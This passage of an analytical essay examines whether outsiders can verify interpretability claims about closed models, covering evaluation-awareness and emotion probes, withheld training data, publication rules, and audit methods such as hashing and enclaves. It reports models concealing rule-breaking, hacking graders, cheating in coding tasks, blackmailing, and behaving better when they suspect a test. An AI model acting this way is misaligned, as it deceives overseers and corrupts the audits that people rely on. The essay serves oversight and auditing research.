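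The extra comparison makes this a better-designed test than a simple reading, but it still doesn't give evidence independent of what the model says about itself. Anthropic chose the position just before the reply because activations there predict the reply's emotional content. If training has taught a model to answer such questions more cheerfully, the probe's readings should change along with the answers. Anthropic treats agreement between probes and self-reports as modest evidence that both track something real, and it doesn't take the probes as evidence for or against experience.

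Anthropic also compared the probes' readings with a language model's ratings of the emotion in each reply. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, so the readings and ratings shared 3% to 21% of their variance. The card lists two dimensions and four groups of emotions for this comparison but reports seven results, including one for calm, which isn't on the list. This is probably a write-up error, but readers can't correct it without the scores.

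The card describes how Anthropic made each tool, but says much less about the texts behind it.

| Tool | Fitting data | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | No account of the training text | Example passages for selected features, steering for some |
| Evaluation-awareness probe | Synthetic pairs, with a phrase quoted | Weak correlation with the verbalizer |
| Emotion vectors | Synthetic stories, with a link to the earlier study | Correlations of 0.18 to 0.46 with rated emotion |
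| Verbalizer | Procedure published a month later | Seven flags in about 2,700 real turns |

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again used interpretability to conclude that the model is aware of breaking rules while it does so. It also measured evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in more detail than before. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarizes the card, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments prone to grader-hacking showed hidden awareness of being graded. The blog puts the actively exploitative share at 6%. If these figures are right, they improve on the reporting in the Mythos Preview card, which called such awareness rare and described two cases.

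Anthropic changed its measure of evaluation awareness again for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools now reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

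Scoring several models on one scale is useful, but the 43% can't be compared with the earlier 29%, which required only some sign of awareness. Treating the rise from 36% to 43% as a real difference between the models also assumes that the tools work equally well on both. If half of each model's transcripts met the standard and there were no false positives, sensitivities of 72% and 86% would produce exactly these two figures.

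The new definition also includes a causal claim, that awareness shapes a choice, based on readings and a judge's opinion. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had tested the effect of awareness directly. In an early version of the model, it suppressed representations related to testing, using unrelated vectors as controls, and repeated the audits. Misbehavior rose moderately, mostly as cooperation with misuse, but stayed below the normal level of Claude Opus 4.6.

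cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior, in either direction or size. On this point, Anthropic's disclosure seems to have become worse since April, even though it now publishes more figures on how common awareness is.

An outside test suggests the effect could be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one coding environment, but in only 7% when the prompt said the environment measured agents' behavior. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls this work very tentative, and it covers only one statement in one artificial environment. It also doesn't validate any internal reading, since telling a model about a test is different from detecting that the model suspects one.

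### What if the readings were wrong?

Some of Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos Preview would survive without any internal readings, while others would largely disappear.

| Conclusion | Behavioral evidence | Internal evidence | Without the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the best-aligned Claude model so far | Audits, misuse tests, pilot use | Supporting | Mostly unchanged |
| Early versions broke rules and hid it | Transcripts of the episodes | Supporting | Unchanged |
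| They recognized this even when they didn't say so | Little beyond the actions themselves | SAE features and verbalizer | Much weaker |
| It privately considers a test in about 29% of audit conversations | Almost none | Verbalizer | No basis for the figure |
| It represents its situation less negatively than earlier models | Interviews and self-ratings | Emotion probes | Only the self-reports remain |

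The overall risk rating depends mainly on behavior. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview rates the risk as very low based on audits, pilot use, training data, experience with earlier models, and Anthropic's monitoring and security. It describes the company's interpretability work on recent models as "limited" and as a further reassurance. Anthropic later raised the rating to low for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with "low" for the newest model but describes marginal judgments under Anthropic's risk policy as "a function of vibes". It would be hard to say how much any single internal reading contributes to such a judgment.

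Still, the behavioral evidence depends on one internal reading more than the ratings suggest. An audit is weak evidence about normal use if the model behaves well because it suspects an audit. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that 29% was low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. That argument would be considerably weaker if the verbalizer missed half the cases.

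By a rough calculation, Mythos 5.2's true rate of misbehavior could be about 1.5 times the rate reported in audits. This assumes that the model recognizes a test in 43% of audits, and that recognition cuts misbehavior by the same proportion as in peralice's experiment, from 34 to 7. The audits would then record 0.57 + 0.43 × 7/34, or about 66%, of the misbehavior they would find if the model never suspected a test. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. Outsiders can improve the second by running more behavioral tests on Fable 5.2, but only Anthropic can check the 43%.

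## Why is the data withheld, and what do publication rules require?

Anthropic does not appear to have explained why it published the prompts for its emotion stories but not the stories themselves. Developers seldom give reasons for withholding the data behind an interpretability tool, so outsiders mostly have to guess. Some of this data would be risky to publish and some would not, so a good reason for withholding one file may not apply to another.

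### Reasons that developers and researchers have given

Google has stated a commercial reason for guarding its models' outputs, which is to prevent distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Google Cloud warns that distilling Gemini without permission breaks Google's terms of service, and Google reports that it has disrupted attempts to copy its models' abilities. Google gives this reason for policing the use of Gemini, so applying it to interpretability data is an inference.

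Some researchers give reasons in the checklist that NeurIPS requires with every paper. One question is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) keeps its high-risk models private but includes its datasets, on the grounds that the datasets are too narrow to pose a high risk. The justification in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) is just "We do not release any models or datasets". This doesn't explain why they are withheld, but it is an adequate answer because the question only concerns safeguards for released material.

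*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that its safety probes work on existing public models and can't generate anything. No ordinary probe can generate text, so misuse is a weak reason to withhold one unless the probe protects a model that people are using.

### Testing the reasons against the data

The other reasons are inferences, and their strength depends on what the developer is withholding. Security is the best reason to withhold a closed model's weights, since anyone who had them could remove the safety training and run the model unmonitored. Some interpretability tools carry the same risk. Claude's natural language autoencoders start as copies of Claude, so releasing one would come close to releasing the model. Releasing a single emotion vector would reveal much less, mainly the width of the residual stream, since the vector has one entry per dimension. Stories and labels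 contain no weights, so releasing them would not carry this risk.

Privacy and misuse are strong reasons for withholding data in other cases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has used their findings in monitoring Gemini. Their data includes attack prompts, jailbreaks and real user traffic with personal information removed. A conversation can identify someone even without a name, and a collection of attack prompts would be useful to attackers. Attackers could also use the data to fit a similar probe to an open model and look for prompts it misses, hoping Gemini's probe would miss them too. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

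These reasons don't cover the whole dataset, though. Some of the harmless examples are synthetic prompts collected for unrelated purposes, and publishing those would probably endanger nobody. Even the full dataset wouldn't be enough to recreate the exact probes, because their performance varied a lot with the random starting values and the team used this variation to pick better probes.

Another worry is that published test data will end up in the training data of later models. Suppose Anthropic released the paired prompts behind its evaluation-awareness probe. A future Claude might learn to recognize them, and the probe could then do well on those prompts without being any better at detecting awareness elsewhere. This is a serious problem for a test that a developer wants to reuse, but it can't affect a model that has already finished training, so releasing the data wouldn't invalidate a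 check of the claims about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic could have the new model write new stories for its next emotion study.

License terms might make an outsider hesitate to publish text that a closed model wrote, but they are a poor reason for a developer to withhold its own model's text, because the developer sets the terms. License terms matter more for the web pages used to train a sparse autoencoder, which often belong to other people. A developer that can't republish those pages can still name the collections they came from and describe the filters.

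Anthropic has a good competitive reason to withhold the Claude post-training transcripts it used for its autoencoders, since they could show a rival how it shapes its models. The emotion stories would be much less useful to a rival. Someone could train a model on them to imitate Claude's fiction, but anyone who pays for access can generate similar stories, as Hollowell did.

The remaining reason is the work of preparing a release, and it is the only one that clearly applies to the emotion stories. Code that depends on a company's internal systems can take considerable work to prepare, but the stories are text and wouldn't take much. If they average 150 words, the full set has about 31 million words, or roughly 185 megabytes of plain text. Compression usually shrinks English prose by more than half, so the stories would probably fit within the 100 megabytes of supplementary material that NeurIPS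 (2026) allows. The neutral dialogues matter less, because Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without the confound removal.

### What conferences and journals require

Publication rules wouldn't have required Anthropic to release the stories either. The leading general machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) encourage authors to share code, but none requires it for an ordinary paper.

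| Venue | Code and data | What reviewers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Encouraged; authors may answer "no" if they justify it | Use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation |
| ICML 2026 | Code encouraged; easy availability counts in decisions | Can choose whether to open supplementary material |
| ICLR 2027 | Code encouraged; a reproducibility statement is optional | Encouraged but not obliged to review supplementary material |
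| TMLR | Both encouraged "whenever possible" | Can choose whether to look at supplementary material |

NeurIPS comes closest to a requirement. It rejects papers without a checklist and expects every paper to offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". It accepts that access to closed models may be limited, but says other researchers should still have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". Its data guidance covers generated data as well as raw data, so it would apply to model-written stories.

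It's debatable whether the emotion study would meet this standard. Outsiders can use the published prompts to compute similar vectors in an open model, and a generous reviewer might accept that as a path to reproduction. A strict reviewer would object that the main results are about Claude, whose activations outsiders can't see. The strict reading seems closer to the standard's wording, which refers to the results and not just the method. But even a "no" isn't normally grounds for rejection. The main exception is when the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

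NeurIPS also lists acceptable reasons for submitting code that others can't run. One is that the code depends on software that isn't open, provided the software doesn't contain the algorithm the paper contributes. A developer could use this exception for the internal systems that run its model, but probably not for the few lines of code that compute and clean an emotion vector.

ICLR publishes submissions and reviews, and for two weeks anyone with an account can comment under their own name. An outsider could use that period to publicly ask for a missing dataset, though the researchers wouldn't have to provide it.

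TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* are useful for work on closed models because they put the most weight on whether the evidence supports the claims. If it doesn't, the researchers can add evidence or claim less. A team that couldn't release the stories it used to compute a vector might claim only that the vector increases blackmail, not that it represents desperation. Readers would then know which part of the finding depended on texts they couldn't see.

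### Publishing on a laboratory's own site

None of these rules applied when Anthropic published the emotion study on its own research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* cites both the page on that site and a preprint of the study, but a preprint doesn't have to pass peer review. Developers also publish their system cards themselves. The subject is suitable for a conference, since *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, another study of emotion inside language models, appeared at ICML 2026.

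Self-publication lets Anthropic publish as soon as the work is ready, at whatever length it needs, while NeurIPS limits the main text of a submission to nine pages. Peer review wouldn't have made the stories public, but at TMLR, for instance, at least three reviewers could have asked for them before an editor decided whether to accept the paper. NeurIPS reviewers have to keep submitted data confidential, so Anthropic could have shown them the stories without publishing anything. NeurIPS also publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper, so readers would have seen Anthropic's justification for any "no" answer.

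Self-publication may also make replication less rewarding. NeurIPS added a track for reproducibility studies in 2026, and its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the scope as work published in top machine-learning conferences and journals since 2025. Read literally, that excludes a rebuild of the self-published emotion study. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* more broadly cover reproducibility studies of any previously published results or claims.

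But TMLR gives its Reproducibility Certification only to studies that add something substantial beyond simple verification, and its editors may reject a plain rerun that offers no wider lesson. This makes sense for a journal that wants interesting papers. Still, a claim about one closed model may need just such a rerun by an independent researcher, who would have trouble getting it published.

### Do tools for open models meet the need?

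Developers voluntarily release a lot, mostly tools for open models. Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on the way to an answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, report that members of Anthropic's fellowship program then released Circuit Tracer, a library that produces such graphs for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They also report that EleutherAI independently released its own library, and that people have made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia without needing their own computing hardware.

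The replications reproduced many of the original findings. For example, when Gemma 2 2B completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". It also used shortcuts that went straight from Dallas to Austin.

The best argument for such releases is that outsiders can use them to find faults in a method. Earlier research found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure and instead show something like a lookup table. This matters for interpreting attribution graphs of closed models, and discovering it didn't require Claude's weights or data.

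However, the same group found that the mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. A finding may be missing from a small model because the model is too weak, not because the original finding was wrong. Trott found that even a very simple mechanism varied with size, as larger Pythia models developed attention to the previous token earlier and more strongly than smaller ones. Researchers also have no clear way to choose a representative sample of language models, so it's hard to say how many open models would be enough. If larger models tend to converge on similar representations, as one hypothesis predicts, tools for the largest open models would be the most informative about Claude.

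Published prompts can be as useful as tools. *Gemotions*, a project on Gemma4-31B, used Anthropic's prompts to generate 171,000 stories with a Gemini model. It then tested the resulting vectors on blackmail, which the rebuilds by Hong, Hollowell and van der Ben and colleagues had not done. Without steering, the model blackmailed in 86% of runs. Adding the "calm" vector lowered this to 82%, and steering toward agitation raised it to about 91%. The effect of calm is in the same direction as in the original finding, but both effects are small, and the 86% baseline left little room for an increase.

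Developers deserve credit for these releases, but someone who questions what the "desperate" vector measures in Claude would learn more from the stories and their labels than from another tool for Gemma.

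## What can stand in for the data when it is not published?

A developer that keeps its fitting data private can still offer outsiders substitutes for it. The weakest is a written description, which outsiders have to take on trust. The strongest let an auditor work with the texts and the closed model without taking a copy of either.

### Describing the dataset

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, covering its purpose, contents, collection and recommended uses. The current version of the paper is in *Communications of the ACM*. Data cards, which Pushkarna and colleagues proposed in 2022, do a similar job. *Croissant* (2024) introduced a metadata format that both people and software can read.

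Croissant is a metadata format maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons, which says about 700,000 datasets use it (MLCommons, 2026). The current *Croissant Format Specification*, version 1.1 (MLCommons, 2026), lets a developer record the origin of a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, so the metadata could identify the model that wrote each story. An extension, the *Croissant RAI Specification* (MLCommons, 2024), adds fields for known biases, labeling methods and the number of human labels per item.

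In 2026, NeurIPS made some of this metadata compulsory for datasets submitted to one of its tracks (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). The guidelines apply to papers in which a dataset is a key part of the contribution, so they wouldn't cover an ordinary paper about emotions in Claude.

To rebuild an interpretability tool, outsiders need at least seven facts about its data: the generating model and version, the exact prompts, the filtering, the label checks, the token positions, the layer and the neutral set. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* has room for the first four, as it covers the model's name and version, the prompting strategy, filtering and validation. But the answers are free text, and NeurIPS only encourages authors to describe how they generated synthetic data. A one-line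 summary of the prompt might be enough for a reviewer, but not for someone trying to regenerate the texts.

There are no fields for token positions, layer or neutral set, and datasheets and data cards don't cover them either. This is understandable, because the layer is a choice in the analysis and not a property of the texts. A developer could put these details in a separate record for the vector and link it to the dataset's record. The table fills in both records for an invented set of 6,000 stories, six for each combination of 20 emotions and 50 topics.

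| Field | Place in the NeurIPS metadata | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model and version | Free text | Model A, release of March 1, 2026, temperature 1.0 |
| Exact prompts | Free text | Full prompt in one file, emotions and topics in two others |
| Filtering | Free text | 6,240 stories written, 240 rejected: 150 named the emotion, 90 had fewer than 60 tokens |
| Label checks | Free text | Two readers, 300 stories drawn at random, 2 mislabeled |
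| Token positions | None | Average from the 50th token to the last |
| Layer | None | Residual stream after layer 20 of 32 |
| Neutral set | None | 500 dialogues in a separate file; components covering 50% of their variance removed |

*What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes "prompt cards" for documenting prompts and recommends describing the data that changes between inputs separately from the fixed context. For the stories, this would mean listing the emotions and topics separately from the instructions. Hollowell's table of choices kept and choices supplied is a good model for documenting the vector, since a developer could have written down everything Hollowell had to supply.

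Data can pass a filter and still have wrong labels. *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (2025) describes a generator of model-written questions that checks whether each item has the right format and the expected fields, which does not rule out a wrong answer. Emotion stories should also be checked for words that name the emotion. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) criticizes earlier studies of emotion circuits for using texts with explicit emotion words, because the circuits might respond to the word "devastated" rather than to its meaning.

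Good documentation would remove many of the guesses that make a reconstruction hard to interpret, but it doesn't verify anything by itself. NeurIPS's validator can test whether a metadata file is complete and whether the data loads, but not whether readers really found only two mislabeled stories. NeurIPS also requires authors to make accepted datasets public, so others can check the description against the data. They can't do this when a developer publishes only the description.

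### A recipe and a random sample

Code that regenerates unpublished data is a better substitute than a description because outsiders can run it. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) comes with its datasets, their splits, the code and a list linking each result file to the paper. The release omits the stored activations and trained SAEs, but the scripts recreate them on a single consumer graphics processor. This works well because the sentence pairs are public and the three models have open weights.

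A recipe for model-written stories is less exact, since each run produces new ones. Outsiders can use it to see what the prompt tends to produce, but they also need a sample of the original stories. The developer may pick its best stories for that sample, so an auditor should choose it at random from the full list.

Suppose an auditor draws 300 stories and finds two whose emotion doesn't match the label. The error rate in the sample is 0.67%, but the rate in the full set could be higher. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the rate p at which an auditor would find two or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time:

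(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850p²(1 − p)²⁹⁸ = 0.025

The solution is p ≈ 0.024, which puts an upper bound of about 2.4% on the error rate. With no errors in the sample, the bound would be 1.2%. The size of the full set hardly matters, so a sample of 300 stories would be almost as informative about 205,200 stories as about 6,000. Reading those 300 stories, at 150 words each, would take about three hours.

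This bound applies to the whole set, not to each emotion. "Desperate" accounts for only 1,200 of the emotion study's 205,200 stories, or 0.6%. If every one of them were mislabeled and all the others were correct, an auditor who sampled 300 stories from the whole set would still have about a 74% chance of finding two errors or fewer. Anyone relying on the "desperate" vector should draw all 300 stories from that emotion and another sample from whatever it is compared with.

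Hollowell's check of a rebuilt story set also found two doubtful stories in 300, but the 300 came from only 30 of the 171 emotions, so the 2.4% bound doesn't apply to the full set. If the stories for ten emotions were all wrong, a random choice of 30 emotions would miss all ten about 14% of the time. A simple random sample of 300 stories from the full set would almost certainly include several of the bad ones.

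A sample can also reveal accidental patterns. If a detail such as sweaty palms appears in 1% of the stories, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. One example wouldn't look like a pattern, though, and an auditor would need more stories per emotion to see whether the detail was unusually common for a particular emotion. Comparing story lengths or word counts between groups requires no judgment, and a few hundred stories per group would be enough to find a large difference.

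### Committing to the files

A developer could undermine random sampling by rewriting a bad story after learning that the auditor has chosen it. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the file before the sample is chosen lets the auditor detect this. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The developer can therefore use the published hash to prove later that the file hasn't changed, without making the file itself public.

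For an emotion vector, the procedure would be:

1. Before the audit, the developer fixes the texts, labels, neutral texts, code and finished vector v, and publishes a dated hash of each.
2. The auditor gets the files under a confidentiality agreement, hashes them again and compares the results with the published hashes.
3. The auditor runs the subject model on the texts and uses the code to compute a new vector, v′.
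4. The auditor takes the vector from the system in which the developer uses it, checks that it matches the published hash, and computes its cosine with v′.

The cosine should be extremely close to 1, as it was when Hollowell recomputed vectors at a different numerical precision. A value of 0.95 (an angle of 18 degrees) would need an explanation.

A hash alone does not show that the developer used the data, because a developer could publish the hash of a carefully cleaned set of stories while using a vector fitted on a different set. The last two steps connect the files to the vector, and they require access to the closed model's activations. Even then, small changes could escape notice. If a developer deleted 12 embarrassing stories out of 1,200 before publishing the hash, the average would barely change.

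To rule out later changes to the data, a developer also has to publish the hash when it fits the tool. If Sofroniew and colleagues published a hash of their stories today, it would commit them to those files but wouldn't prove that they used the same files in April.

Refitting works best for difference-of-means vectors, because computing them involves no randomness once the texts exist. For an SAE, the auditor would also need the random seed and the order of the training text, and the effects of small hardware differences can add up over a long training run. Refitting could also be too expensive, as with natural language autoencoders.

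Hashing tools are simple and already in use. *Tiny QA Benchmark++* gives each item a SHA-256 hash. If the emotion study did the same, an auditor could choose 300 item numbers after the hashes were public, ask for those stories and check each one against its hash without seeing the rest. The developer should add a secret random string to each item before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise guess short or predictable content. A file of 20 yes-or-no labels, for example, has only about a million possible versions, and a computer can hash them all in seconds.

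Croissant also has a field for each file's SHA-256 hash, and MLCommons strongly recommends including the hash for datasets with numbered versions. Recomputing the hashes is still worthwhile, because two in the specification's opening example have 32 characters, half the correct length.

### Tests that outsiders write

Auditors who want to know whether a finished tool detects something may not need the data used to fit it. They can write the validation texts themselves and keep the labels secret. The developer should publish a hash of the tool before seeing the texts, so that it can't adjust the tool afterwards. The developer then runs the tool and returns one score per text, and the auditors compare the scores with their labels.

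This test could provide the error rates missing from the Mythos Preview card. If outsiders supply 1,000 texts that definitely lack the property and the tool flags ten, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the earlier example, where a verbalizer flags 6.5% of turns and has an assumed sensitivity of 80%, this would put the true rate between about 6% and 7.5%. Without the test, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 8%.

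The labels are again the hard part, because outsiders can tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, but they can't tell whether a model suspects a test that way. For evaluation awareness, a sealed test set would show only whether the tool's scores differ between kinds of text, which is a much weaker result than showing that the tool detects suspicion.

The developer also has to see the texts to run them through the model, so the test set may not stay secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection from developers as much as developers need it from evaluators, because otherwise the evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. Because leaks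 can also be accidental, an outsider who has to trust the developer should use a sealed test set only once.

The outsiders also have no proof that the scores came from the tool and model in question. A dishonest developer could edit the scores, or run the test several times and report the best result. Such cheating would be much riskier if an auditor recomputed a few scores on the developer's premises for comparison.

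The crossed design still needs results from the closed model on outsiders' texts, and the same arrangement could supply them. For example, Anthropic could fit emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Van der Ben and colleagues' 3,078 public stories and publish the correlations with human ratings, without revealing the vectors or any of its own stories.

### Access on the developer's premises

On-site access lets an auditor do nearly everything an internal researcher can. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the weights and activations, and outside-the-box access covers other material, such as training data, code and internal test results.

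Verifying a claim about a model's internal states takes both white-box access (to the model's internals) and outside-the-box access (to the data behind the claim). With only Claude's activations, an auditor could find out what the "desperate" vector responds to, but couldn't trace an odd result to the stories used to fit it. With only the stories, an auditor could look for confounds in them, but couldn't check that the vector came from them. Anthropic could grant an auditor's request for "full access to the model" without providing the stories.

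Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its parameters. A secure room at the developer's office is one way to provide this, and auditors could read the unreleased stories there too.

Such access seems to be rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals and training data as "currently highly limited". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations haven't included developers' live internal systems, although on-site evaluations are common in industries such as nuclear power. Trask and colleagues are somewhat more positive, reporting that many evaluators get direct access to weights for work such as probing activations and steering. For frontier models, though, they report that these evaluators are mostly people with close ties to the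 developer, such as its employees.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with models that recognize tests, and cites the steering experiments on Mythos Preview as an example of what this access would allow. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access, but models that recognize tests are a real problem for audits that look only at behavior.

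*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) is more selective. It places white-box access at the highest of three levels and suggests it for models with large jumps in capability, when a deployment decision depends on the results, or when privacy-preserving tools make it practical. The emotion vectors of an older model wouldn't obviously qualify, but an interpretability finding that supports a release decision might.

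On-site work convinces the auditor more than it convinces anyone else. Readers who can't see the files have to trust the auditor's competence and independence instead of the developer's. The auditor also depends on the developer to supply the right files and the right model. Hashes from before the visit help with this. The developer can usually watch the auditor's tests, so the auditor's own texts are no longer secret.

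### Computing without showing the files

Confidential computing could protect both sides. It uses an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a hash of the software in the enclave. Outsiders can check this signature before they send any data, a process called attestation.

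An enclave normally protects one customer from a cloud company. Trask and colleagues adapted the idea to protect a developer and an evaluator from each other. One of them starts the enclave, and both check its signed hash. Each then uploads its code and private files, reviews the other's code and approves the run. Parts of the code can stay hidden if they use only approved functions that can't send data out. The enclave then releases the agreed results and shuts down.

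The researchers tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model. The evaluators used private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark and a separate private set from Singapore's AI safety institute. For the AILuminate test, staff at the nonprofit AVERI decrypted and judged the outputs. The researchers report a computing overhead of less than 5% and identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

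The protection was weaker than the design is meant to provide. Google's model used proprietary code that the evaluators couldn't fully inspect or restrict to the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact operating system, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together. In this pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model, so the evaluators had to trust the same company the enclave was meant to stop from seeing their prompts.

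### A limited view of the internals

The Gemini test covered only prompts and outputs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would extend the approach to internal computations. In this "glass-box" evaluation, an enclave would protect the model and the evaluator's materials. A standard Evaluation Instrumentation Interface would let the evaluator request measurements of the model's internals without seeing its parameters, and a controlled exit would limit how much information can leave. The proposal also describes three ways to set up the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties.

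To check an emotion vector, for instance, an auditor might submit stories and use the interface to compute a new vector inside the enclave. The interface could return only the cosine between that vector and the developer's. A cosine rounded to three decimal places has 2,001 possible values, so it reveals about 11 bits. A single activation with 5,000 entries of 16 bits each contains 80,000 bits, and an auditor who could export millions of activations might help a rival imitate the model. Limiting the output could make a developer much more willing to take part.

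An interface that returns one number per request would also limit what the auditor can discover. Smith and colleagues, for instance, noticed the telltale question marks in their harmless prompts only by inspecting an SAE feature. The auditor could test a suspicion but may never see the detail that would prompt one. A workable interface would probably need to release some examples as well as statistics, at least when the texts aren't sensitive.

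*INTCC* (2026), which proposes a framework for interactive confidential computing, points out that attestation covers the software an enclave starts with but can't be used to approve an analyst's later commands in advance. This is a problem for interpretability researchers, who often choose their next test after seeing the last result. The developer would need some way to check each command, but the auditor might not want the developer to see them all.

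There appears to be no published case of outsiders using an enclave to examine a frontier model's activations. Trask and colleagues' pilot comes closest. They call the Gemini model "frontier-class", although it was one of Google's lighter models. An earlier pilot in 2024 involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but it used GPT-2 and five rows of data. The glass-box proposal describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but its interface still needs to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use.

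Model size is one remaining obstacle. The Gemini pilot used a single H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such processors just to store its weights, and the enclave would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

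An enclave could also prove that the developer used the data, which a hash alone can't do. If the developer fitted the vector inside an enclave, the software could sign a record containing the hashes of the texts, the model and the finished vector. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for grant evaluation, with signed outputs and a log that reveals any tampering.

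Such a record would prove which texts produced the vector, but not that the texts were free of confounds such as length. The enclave would also have to test for confounds, for example by measuring how well word counts and length alone predict the labels, and release the scores. These tests need only the texts and labels, so a developer could run them in a small enclave and keep its model outside.

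## What should auditors and regulators ask for before relying on such claims?

Nearly every alternative to publishing the training data requires the developer's cooperation, and a developer with a weak result has little reason to cooperate. Laws and official codes can compel some of this. Parts of the EU and Illinois rules are worded broadly enough that an auditor or regulator might obtain the data used to fit an interpretability tool, though the rules don't mention such data.

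### What the EU rules reach

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document adversarial testing (Future of Life Institute, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The article doesn't mention interpretability. Until a formal European standard exists, developers can follow an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

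The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary but much more specific. Appendix 3.1 says that evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggests ways to demonstrate each, such as controlling for confounding variables and keeping test data out of training for internal validity. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A developer can demonstrate it by securely giving enough of its evaluation data and code to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

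These are the right standards for a probe, if a probe counts as part of an evaluation. The Code defines a model evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk, so a probe used to detect deception before a release should qualify. A developer could reply that the probe only helps its staff interpret an evaluation. The developer could also demonstrate reproducibility in another of the suggested ways, such as a successful peer review, without sharing the texts.

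Appendix 3.2 of the Code tells developers to minimize the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately underperforming on it. A developer might therefore cite a low reading for evaluation awareness as evidence that its other evaluations are sound, and an error in that reading would weaken all of those evaluations.

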